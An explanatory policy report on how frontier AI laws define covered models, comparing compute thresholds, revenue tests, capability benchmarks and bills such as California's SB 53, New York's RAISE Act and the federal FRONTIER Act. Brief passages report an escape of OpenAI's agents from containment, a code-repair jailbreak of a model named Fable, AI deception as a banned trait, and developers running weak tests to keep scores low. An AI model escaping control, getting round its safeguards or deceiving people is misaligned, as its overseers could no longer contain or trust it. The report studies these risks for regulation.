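California's SB 1047 set its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and also required that the computing power used for training cost more than $100 million. Both conditions concern the model, so the bill would have covered a start-up that spent $120 million on a single run above the compute threshold, but not a very rich company that trained an $80 million model.

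Whether a model meets the cost condition depends on how its training cost is estimated. At Heim and Koessler's rate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, the imaginary model with 1.2 × 10^26 would cost $84 million and fall below the cost floor. The hardware example puts it above the floor, because running 35,000 chips for 100 days takes 84 million chip-hours, which at the same $1.80 an hour comes to $151 million. The estimates differ because Heim and Koessler's figure implies that each chip does more useful work per hour. A bill with a cost floor has to specify whose prices to use, and it is more likely to cover a developer that trains inefficiently than one that gets the same result for less money.

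The $100 million floor has one advantage over a bare compute threshold, which is that it would keep exempting developers with modest budgets even if nobody updated the law. The computation that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, so $100 million buys more and more operations. If it buys 1.4 × 10^26 in one year, it will buy about 2.8 × 10^26 two years later. But the floor would also exempt more models as they became cheaper to train, including some as capable as those it once covered.

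Some versions of the bill would also have covered models with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge" but says such fudges are sometimes necessary in a fast-moving industry.

### Disputes over what to count

The formula gives the size of one training run, but developers also use computation in many other ways to make a model. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because scaling laws describe pretraining, later training usually added about 1 percent to the total, and remeasuring a model after every round of fine-tuning would be a heavy burden. The second reason is weaker now that post-training's share has grown. The EU's broader rule generally requires providers to count all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities before they release it, and to keep counting afterward.

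Synthetic data, meaning text that one model generates to train another, shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^24 operations. A larger model, with one trillion parameters, generated two trillion of those tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, which adds 4 × 10^24. The total is 1.12 × 10^25, so the company has to notify the Commission. If the company kept only ten of every 100 samples the larger model generated, all 100 would still count.

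The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer may not be able to distinguish it from other public text. The company in the example could get back under the threshold by publishing its two trillion tokens, but this would also give them to its competitors, which probably makes the loophole unattractive.

Distillation is a more serious gap. The computation used to train the larger model does not count toward the smaller one, even if the same company built both. A developer could spend 10^26 operations on a model that it keeps to itself, then sell a distilled version whose own total is modest. Adding the larger model's training to the smaller one's total would close the gap, but almost every small model distilled from a frontier model would then count as a frontier model, and the threshold would no longer separate weak models from strong ones. The power to designate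 models below the threshold seems a better answer, at least where officials know enough to use it.

Failed runs and exploratory research don't count toward a model's official compute total if they improve the model only through lessons people learn from them. This is defensible for a rule about models, because an abandoned experiment leaves nothing in the next model's parameters. But two models with the same total can have taken very different amounts of research to develop.

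That exemption becomes harder to apply when AI systems do the research. Suppose a group of models runs thousands of experiments, discovers a better architecture (the arrangement of a network's parameters) and uses it in a new training run. No person has learned a lesson, so the wording of the exemption does not fit, and under the general rule the experiments' compute would seem to count. If an engineer read the results and started the same run, that compute would apparently be exempt. The European Commission expects its list of exemptions to change as the technology changes. Counting the compute would not solve the problem anyway, because every later model can use the more efficient architecture without repeating the search.

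With continual learning, a model keeps training after its release, so its training compute may never have a final total. The Commission treats everything the provider does after the start of the main pretraining run as development of the same model, which stops a provider from splitting one large run into several small ones. If a company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and adds 1.2 × 10^24 every three months, the model will cross the threshold with its second update. Different rules apply when another company does the extra training.

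Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow for an incomplete count by setting the threshold about ten times lower. Post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, and the lower threshold would leave room for future improvements of this kind. Transformer suggests also considering the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even inference. Counting inference would cover systems that owe their ability to long reasoning. But nobody can total inference compute before release, so the threshold would lose its main advantage.

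### How many models the thresholds cover

A compute threshold is a useful filter only if a manageable number of models exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that number by estimating the world's total AI compute and dividing it among models. Kumar and Manning assume that the total grows by a factor of about 4.1 each year, and that developers use 40 percent of it in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028, to train models they release. They also assume that the largest model takes 5 to 50 percent of each year's training compute and that the rest is divided among models as it was from 2017 to 2023. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with different values. When they applied the method to 2020 through 2023, the true counts fell within its 90 percent intervals.

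Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects hardware prices, training length and investment in the largest training run, then estimates how many other models will be released and how large they will be relative to the largest. It counts a model and its post-trained versions once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model built from V3, count as one. The table gives median forecasts of the cumulative number of models, with 90 percent intervals in parentheses.

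| End of year | Above 10^25 (Kumar and Manning) | Above 10^26 (Kumar and Manning) | Above 10^26 (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | |
| 2029 | | | over 200 |

The medians for the end of 2026 are close, but the uncertainty is large. Epoch AI also modeled a conservative scenario, in which investment levels off and the number of models above 10^26 FLOP rises from about 10 at the start of 2027 to 61 by 2030. In its aggressive scenario, investment booms and spreads across many developers, and the number rises from about 80 to 528 over the same period. Both forecasts draw on a database of notable models that misses many smaller ones, so they are more likely to undercount as a threshold falls further behind the frontier. Some developers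 will not offer their models in the EU or the United States, so neither forecast is a count of the models a law would cover.

In mid-2025, actual counts were in line with the forecasts. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that it could not rule out. They came from 12 developers, including the oil company Saudi Aramco. Only two had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months.

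These counts are uncertain because many developers no longer publish the details needed to calculate training compute. Epoch AI estimated some models' compute from their test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against models whose compute is known. Because those estimates assume that compute and ability are related, they can't also serve as evidence that compute predicts ability. A regulator that can demand the developer's own figures has much better information than the public.

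### Why a fixed threshold covers more each year

A pattern in Kumar and Manning's data explains the growth in the number of models above a fixed threshold. If models are grouped into bands that each cover a tenfold range of training compute, developers use about ten times as much compute on each band as on the one below it. Each model in the higher band also uses about ten times as much, so every band holds roughly the same number of models, about 15 new ones a year in the forecast. Fourfold annual growth moves the frontier up by about 0.6 of a band, so the number of new models above a fixed threshold should rise by about nine each year. The forecast's medians fit this well, with 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

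More companies can also afford to reach the threshold over time, so it gradually stops exempting small developers. If the price of computation keeps halving about every two years, a run that cost $7 million in 2024 will cost less than $2 million by the end of 2028. Chips are also becoming more plentiful. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

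It isn't clear that regulators should raise the compute threshold. Because algorithms improve, a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2028 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023. If a certain level of ability is dangerous no matter how many companies have reached it, there is a case for lowering the threshold. Heim and Koessler see reasons to raise it if models just above it prove harmless or oversight becomes too costly, and to lower it if society adapts too slowly to what such models can do.

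Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold that moves with the frontier. It would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest one so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so a regulator could plan its staffing. However, developers would need to know the size of the largest training run, which a competitor may keep secret, so the regulator would have to publish a figure every few months. The rule would also stop covering new models of a given size once someone had trained a much larger one, even if they were as dangerous as before.

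## The case for regulating models by capability

Even a compute threshold that moves with the frontier measures only the computing power used to train a model. Legislators worry about what the model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and a capability test measures that directly. A capability test would also treat two models with identical abilities alike. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, notes that such models can face different rules under a compute test because one developer trained more efficiently or derived its model from a stronger one.

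A capability threshold should also last longer than one based on a proxy such as compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock and colleagues, Institute for Law & AI) points out that such a proxy can stop tracking capability. A model that matches last year's best still meets last year's capability threshold, however little compute it took.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined the models it covered mainly by their abilities. The definition applied to large, broadly trained models that performed at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples were making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its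 developer added safeguards. The order is best known for its threshold of 10^26 operations, but that number was a placeholder until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions.

California legislators tried to define covered models partly by ability. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model that could reasonably be expected to do as well on common benchmarks (standardized sets of tasks or questions) as a model trained with that much computation in 2024. The second clause would have been hard to apply because no such model existed in 2024, so developers would have had to guess its scores. The best models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, and the first to pass 10^26, Grok 3, came out in February 2025. Legislators later dropped the clause and added the $100 million cost floor.

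### A definition that officials keep up to date

Maldonado would have Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models, to write a definition based on the abilities relevant to the risks in question. CAISI would consult companies and revise the definition regularly. Anthropic has also suggested a capability threshold, though only as a later step.

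Maldonado wants the proposal's definition to follow dangerous abilities and to cover a relatively small number of models, but these aims may conflict. Both are possible while only a few companies can build a model that helps with a biological weapon. If 40 companies can do so by 2029, a definition based on danger would cover all 40. To keep the group small, CAISI would have to exempt most of them, even though their models would be as dangerous as the ones it covered at first.

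CAISI would therefore have to choose between a fixed bar and one that rises with the best models. A fixed bar suits a law meant to prevent a particular harm, since a model that can cause that harm stays dangerous no matter how many others can cause it. A rising bar suits a law meant to give officials early warning of new abilities.

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold that rises as the best models improve. It tests whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it uses training compute to presume that a model has them. Officials are to judge these capabilities with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, but the Act names no benchmark. It also leaves open how close a model must come to the best one to match it, and whether it must do so on every kind of task. A strict reading would cover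 only the leading model and its equals, leaving out a company clearly in second place, while a loose reading could cover a dozen companies.

Bullock and colleagues also consider defining frontier models by how unfamiliar they are. The US Toxic Substances Control Act takes this approach to chemicals, requiring manufacturers to get a license to make any substance that is not on a government list of known chemicals. A similar AI law would cover a new model only until officials understood its abilities and risks. This would keep the number of covered models small without any change to the rule, but officials would still need a way to decide when they understood a model well enough.

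### How officials would run the test

A law could cover any model that succeeds at least 80 percent of the time at breaking into computer systems, on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Whether a model meets this seemingly precise threshold depends heavily on how much inference compute the testers allow.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect by giving the same models increasingly large token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with 2.5 million tokens per task, frontier models could complete cyber tasks of roughly two hours at 80 percent reliability. With 50 million tokens, the figure rose to about 14 hours. The imaginary law would cover these models only at the larger budget.

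A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because the tokens a model needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. In a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. More compute does not help on every test, however. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

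A regulation could require testers to keep raising the budget until the score levels off, and AISI is trying to work out how large a budget that takes. Or it could set the budget at what a realistic attacker could afford. The second rule follows the danger more closely, but a model could cross the threshold two years after its release without anyone having changed it, because attackers can afford more tokens as prices fall.

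Regulating by capability also requires someone to run the tests. The developer knows the model best and has a version without safeguards, but it benefits from a low score. Government testers have no such interest, but they need access to the model, skilled staff and a lot of computing power. The cheapest credible arrangement would probably be for the developer to run all the tests and for officials to repeat a sample.

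When a model should be tested depends on the harm it could cause. Testing just before release is enough if the danger comes from how customers use the model, but a model that could escape or sabotage its developer needs testing before staff start using it. Testers must also contain such a model well, as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed.

The choice of tasks is the most political part of designing a capability test. A broad exam covering mathematics, programming and general knowledge would identify the most capable models, while tests on pathogens or computer intrusion would identify models with specific dangerous skills. Testers would need to keep some tasks secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass or fail.

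### What a capability index could support

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a well-developed example of a broad exam. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, using a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that

expected score = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise above that point. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test. The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

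These were the leading scores in December 2025. Developers have since released much stronger models, but the scores show how a legal threshold would work.

| Model | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 151.54–158.38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152.88 | 149.75–156.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | 148.95–156.95 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.33 | 148.01–152.54 |
| GPT-5.1 | 150.25 | 148.79–152.00 |
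| GPT-5 | 150.00 | fixed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.93 | 146.57–152.57 |

A threshold of 150 would have covered six models and exempted Claude Opus 4.5, which missed it by 0.07 of a point. That gap is too small to show that the model was below the threshold, because the uncertainty interval around its score is six points wide. If officials had to be confident that a model was over the threshold, they could have covered only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, whose score is 150 by definition. Covering every model that might be over it would have brought the total to nine, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which scored 145.27.

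A rising bar causes a different problem, because models can drop out of coverage without becoming any safer. Suppose the law covers any model that scores within five points of the best. On November 17, 2025, GPT-5 Pro led with 150.33, and the law would have covered eight models. Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day, which would have raised the bar from 145.33 to 148.99. Five of the eight, including Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would have dropped out.

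A fixed capability threshold covers more models over time, much as a fixed compute threshold does. GPT-4 scored 125.80 when it came out in March 2023. Two years later, Google's Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small open-weight model, scored 130.72.

The index could still be useful in law where the gaps are large. A European company whose model scored 130 when the best scored 154 would have good evidence that its model lacked high-impact capabilities. An agency could also use the index to choose which models to test more closely. But the index would be a poor basis for a fine or a criminal charge in a close case, because a model's score can change when Epoch adds new results and each score applies to the model as run with particular settings. Epoch's score for Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, comes from a version with a fixed allowance for reasoning.

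The index also measures general ability, so a model with a middling score might still be excellent at finding software flaws. A public index doesn't help with models that a company keeps for its own use, unless the law gives officials access to them.

### Testing too late, or not at all

Bullock and colleagues conclude that capability definitions can govern the period between training and release but are hard to use for regulating how companies develop models, because a model can't be tested until it exists. Under a pure capability test, a company would train a model for months before learning that it should have been guarding the model against theft.

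Forecasts could narrow this gap, and the European Commission already accepts predicted test results from companies that dispute its presumption. If a developer's last model met the capability threshold, a legislature could also treat its next one as covered until tests showed otherwise. This would work well for established laboratories but badly for a newcomer, whose first dangerous model would have no predecessor.

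A second weakness of capability tests is that a low score may show only that the testers stopped early, whereas a high score shows that the model has the ability. AISI treats any score that is still rising at the end of a test as a lower bound. A capability test is therefore better at proving that a law covers a model than that it doesn't. The remedy is to accept a low score as evidence that a model falls outside the law only when the tester has used a required minimum of compute and can show that results had leveled off. That minimum would need frequent revision, since AISI found that newer models gain more from extra compute. The past year's progress on cyber tasks was about 60 percent faster when measured at 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million.

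Developers also have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warned. Suppose a company suspects that its new model could help design a pathogen. If a thorough test confirms this, the company has to pay for audits and better security. If it runs no test, officials may never be able to show that the law applies. The company would do even better to run a weak test, with few tokens and no scaffolding, and truthfully report a low score.

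A capability rule seems to need a second trigger, such as compute or spending, to select the models to test. Requiring tests for every model would impose the burden that a compute filter is meant to avoid. Presuming that any untested model is dangerous would impose the same burden on thousands of harmless models.

Companies have less incentive to understate a model's general ability, because they publish benchmark scores to attract customers and could hardly deny those scores to a regulator.

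### Vague standards in court

American courts have made it riskier for Congress to write a loose definition and let an agency fill it in. Until 2024, a doctrine called *Chevron* deference required federal judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and an agency's reading now prevails only if it persuades the judge.

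Bullock and colleagues illustrate the change with a dispute over motors. A federal law sets efficiency standards for a "small electric motor", and in 2010 the Department of Energy decided that this included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to qualify. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today a judge would instead decide which side had the better reading. An agency that had to interpret "highly capable model" would face the same kind of lawsuit, with far more money at stake.

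Congress can avoid most of this by expressly authorizing an agency to define the term, as Maldonado proposes for CAISI. If Congress lets the agency adjust only a compute figure, the agency can't switch to a better measure later. But if Congress lets it regulate whatever it considers dangerous, opponents could argue that Congress has given away too much of its power. Current law requires Congress to supply only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, which is an easy standard to meet, but some commentators expect the Supreme Court to tighten it.

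The slow pace of rulemaking is a harder problem. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments, answer them and then wait at least 30 to 60 days. The whole process can take from several months to several years, and White House review of major rules often adds months. AISI had estimated, using its smaller token budget, that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would grow about eightfold while a 14-month rulemaking was under way. Congress could shorten the process by statute, and agencies can skip parts of it for good cause.

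Export controls on supercomputers show how a threshold based on computing power can become outdated. In the 1990s, US officials defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept reaching that threshold, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. A capability test could also become outdated once most models pass it.

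### Official judgment without a published test

In June 2026, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without having published criteria for which capabilities would justify such an order. The administration's stated reason was a jailbreak of Fable, which officials had learned about from Amazon. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote a critical account of the suspension in *AI #173* while it was still in force.

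According to Mowshowitz, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to fix some code. Fable would refuse to attack a server, but it would find and repair weaknesses in code that a user supplied, and the user could then exploit those weaknesses elsewhere. Officials wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak before Fable returned. Mowshowitz considers that impossible because a model that can write secure code can also recognize insecure code. If he is right, any test of hacking ability will cover nearly every model that is very good at programming.

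He also writes that Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could easily identify the weaknesses in the demonstration. A published threshold would have covered those models too, or required officials to explain what Fable could do that the other two could not. There may have been a good explanation, since Fable was a much stronger model overall. But the suspension ended through informal negotiations, which gave other developers no standard for checking their own models.

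An executive order that President Trump signed the same month also relies on official judgment. It set up a voluntary process for sharing frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The director of the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage and protects government networks, decides which models are covered. The director can consider classified evidence about attackers and can decide faster than an agency can write a rule. But a developer can't determine in advance, by testing its model, whether the order will cover it. That would matter little if the program were truly voluntary, but Ball has argued that it became compulsory in practice.

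### The Sanders-Casar precursor traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill combines a compute test with capability tests. It would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would also permanently ban superintelligence, defined as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

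Small differences in wording can change which systems are banned. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, described systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Later descriptions require a system to exceed human performance. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. Because that term usually means AI that roughly equals human ability, Brockman's remark could have been evidence, under the earlier wording, that his company was selling a banned product.

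The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six listed traits include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, to improve the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

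Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that these traits describe systems already in use. A system with even one of them would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. Schlangen's best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. In it, the sponsors say that AI models can already get around restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are among the listed traits.

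He is probably right about the scope. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could dispute whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill sets no minimum for "automate". The deception trait could cover even more models, since many ordinary chatbots can write a convincing lie on request.

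Covering existing systems may be partly what the sponsors want. In the same press release, Casar promised that the bill would immediately halt dangerous capabilities such as AI developing new AI in place of humans, though he also told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems. The more serious problem is that developers can't tell from the list which of their models are illegal. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. Companies could tolerate this uncertainty much more easily in a reporting law than in a law with these penalties.

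Biden's executive order covered similar abilities but required a "high" level of performance, or a "substantial" reduction in the difficulty of making a weapon. Those words are vague too, but they at least exclude trivial cases. A criminal law would need a more precise test, such as the share of a fixed set of research tasks that a model can complete without help on a stated budget.

A British bill introduced the same month defines superintelligence by its effect on the state. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes a definition covering systems that can seriously damage national security because they can neutralize, displace or circumvent the authorities. The definition excludes a model that is merely better than people at most office work. But no one can safely test whether a model could overpower a government, so officials would have to infer that ability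 from lesser ones. The bill accordingly provides for monitoring and restricting "precursors" such as the resources used to build these systems.

Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses that term once, without defining it.

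## Laws and bills that test both the model and the company

According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, and all three test the model by its training compute and then the developer by its revenue. None of these laws relies on a capability test. Two proposals in Congress and one from Anthropic also test both the model and the company.

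Each condition excludes companies that the other alone would wrongly cover. A supermarket chain with $60 billion in sales would meet any revenue threshold, but the model condition excludes it because it has never trained a model with 10^26 operations. The company condition exempts a start-up that has trained one such model but earns $30 million a year and would struggle to pay for audits.

The company condition matters more as computing gets cheaper. A fixed compute threshold exempts fewer start-ups each year, while a $500 million revenue test would still exempt most of them.

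The model condition in turn makes the company condition easier to draft. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text has no compute threshold, so it has to describe general-purpose research and count only spending on it. A combined test can count all of a firm's revenue, because a firm without a frontier model isn't covered however much it earns.

Legislators can combine the conditions in two ways. They can impose duties only on developers that meet both, or they can cover every developer that meets the model condition and use the company condition to decide how much each has to do. Anthropic's framework takes the first approach and California's law takes the second. LawAI favored something like the second in its comments to California's working group on frontier AI, which called compute an excellent initial filter but recommended pairing it with tools such as tiered requirements and exemptions.

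### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces the statute, whose triggers depend on a series of definitions. The first defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A system that only forecasts the weather doesn't qualify, however much computation went into it.

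A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations closes a small gap, because a developer could do some of the arithmetic in whole numbers. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A model that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore crosses the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The count is harder to make when a different company did the original training.

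A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The definition includes computing power that the developer "intends to use", so a company that plans to use 2 × 10^26 operations in a training run is a frontier developer as soon as the run begins. The status has no end date, so a company that trained one frontier model and then gave up on AI would still fit the definition.

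A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue, from all lines of business, in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. A frontier developer with $20 million in revenue is therefore large if a company with $3 billion in revenue owns it, but the revenue of an investor with a small stake and no control doesn't count. Because the test uses the previous year, a developer whose revenue rises from $300 million in 2026 to $900 million in 2027 becomes large in January 2028.

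Every frontier developer, however small, must publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on those uses, a website, and a way to contact the company. The report need not mention risk. The developer must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any critical safety incident, such as loss of control of a model that injures someone, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

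A large developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, protects unreleased parameters from theft and manages the risks of using its models internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Its release reports must summarize its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use.

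SB 53 uses compute alone to decide who has its lighter duties, and both compute and company size to decide who has the heavier ones. Under the lighter duties, a small developer with the most capable model in the world would have to disclose which languages the model supports, but not whether anyone had tested its ability to help with biological weapons.

Some of the large developer's duties apply to the whole company, including its internal governance, which is part of what Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted. But the framework only has to cover frontier models. In their example, a capable agent is paired with a weaker model that contains information about biological weapons. The weaker model would not need its own assessment. The agent's assessment should still cover a joint attack, because the statute excludes harm done in combination with other software only when the frontier model did not materially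 contribute to it.

The revenue figure was partly a political concession. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill's sponsors narrowed it to answer opponents by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold. Shortly after the last amendments, the committee recorded support from Anthropic and opposition from two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress.

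Legislators knowingly left out smaller companies. They wrote in the statute's findings that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California may then need another law.

### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was more like SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power, with a separate clause for distilled models. It covered only developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing power for training frontier models. Most developers of a frontier model met this condition automatically, because a single model already cost that much.

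Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 replaced the cost floor with California's revenue test. Hochul said the aim was to build on California's framework and give the leading technology states a common benchmark. Developers benefit because they can now use one calculation to determine their tier in both states. The change also fits a pattern that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

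The change made the law stricter for some companies and weaker for others. A company with $2 billion in revenue that trained a model above 10^26 operations for $80 million would not have been covered by the original act, but now has the full set of duties. A start-up with $150 million in revenue that spent $200 million on its training run would have had the full set, but now has only the lighter duties. The new test follows a company's ability to pay for compliance more closely than the old one did, but follows the size of its AI effort less closely.

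Illinois adopted the same two tiers in SB 315. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the three state laws with a federal draft, notes that all of them apply the revenue condition only to large developers. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. New York and Illinois can also fine a repeat offender up to $3 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. Both states require large developers to keep their ownership filings up to date, which should help officials work out whose revenue to add together.

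Illinois's main addition is a requirement that large developers hire independent auditors. California's legislators had dropped audits and raised the revenue threshold in the same round of concessions. Illinois brought audits back but kept the higher threshold, so only developers above the $500 million threshold must pay for audits, one of the most expensive duties in any of the three laws.

### The two House proposals

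The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 added a revenue condition to the lower tier as well. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has trained or begun to train a frontier model and it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Above $500 million, it becomes a large frontier developer. The compute threshold is again 10^26. A laboratory that had trained a frontier model but had no revenue would not have to report anything to the government, even after a serious accident.

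Under the draft's heaviest duty, every large developer would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by the government, to judge whether the developer was doing enough about catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that these reviews would begin within a year of enactment and recur every six months.

Seven weeks later the sponsors changed the triggers. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, has three tiers. Any company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. It is a large frontier developer if, over the past 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds over the same period are more than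 $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending. The bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

In a statement from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said that tying coverage to AI research spending would limit the bill to a handful of companies and spare start-ups. The bill's spending figures cover three years, so a company reaches $1 billion by spending an average of $333 million a year, a third of the rate in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text.

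The bill counts money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for it, so a company can't lower its total by spreading a cost over several years in its books. But because spending on security and safety tests counts, a developer close to the $1 billion threshold could cross it by doing more of either. The definition also covers every kind of AI, including the systems a retailer uses to forecast sales. This does little harm here because a retailer with no frontier model stays outside all three tiers, but it would be a serious flaw in a test that looked only at the company.

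Officials would recalculate a developer's status on the first day of each month. If a company's three-year spending passes $1 billion on May 10, it becomes large on June 1 and has 90 days to publish its framework, provided the law has been in force for at least a year. California might not treat a fast-growing company as large until the following January. The bill's definition of an affiliate should be corrected, because it mentions only control "through an intermediary" and, read literally, could miss a parent company that owns its AI laboratory directly. California's definition covers both direct and indirect control.

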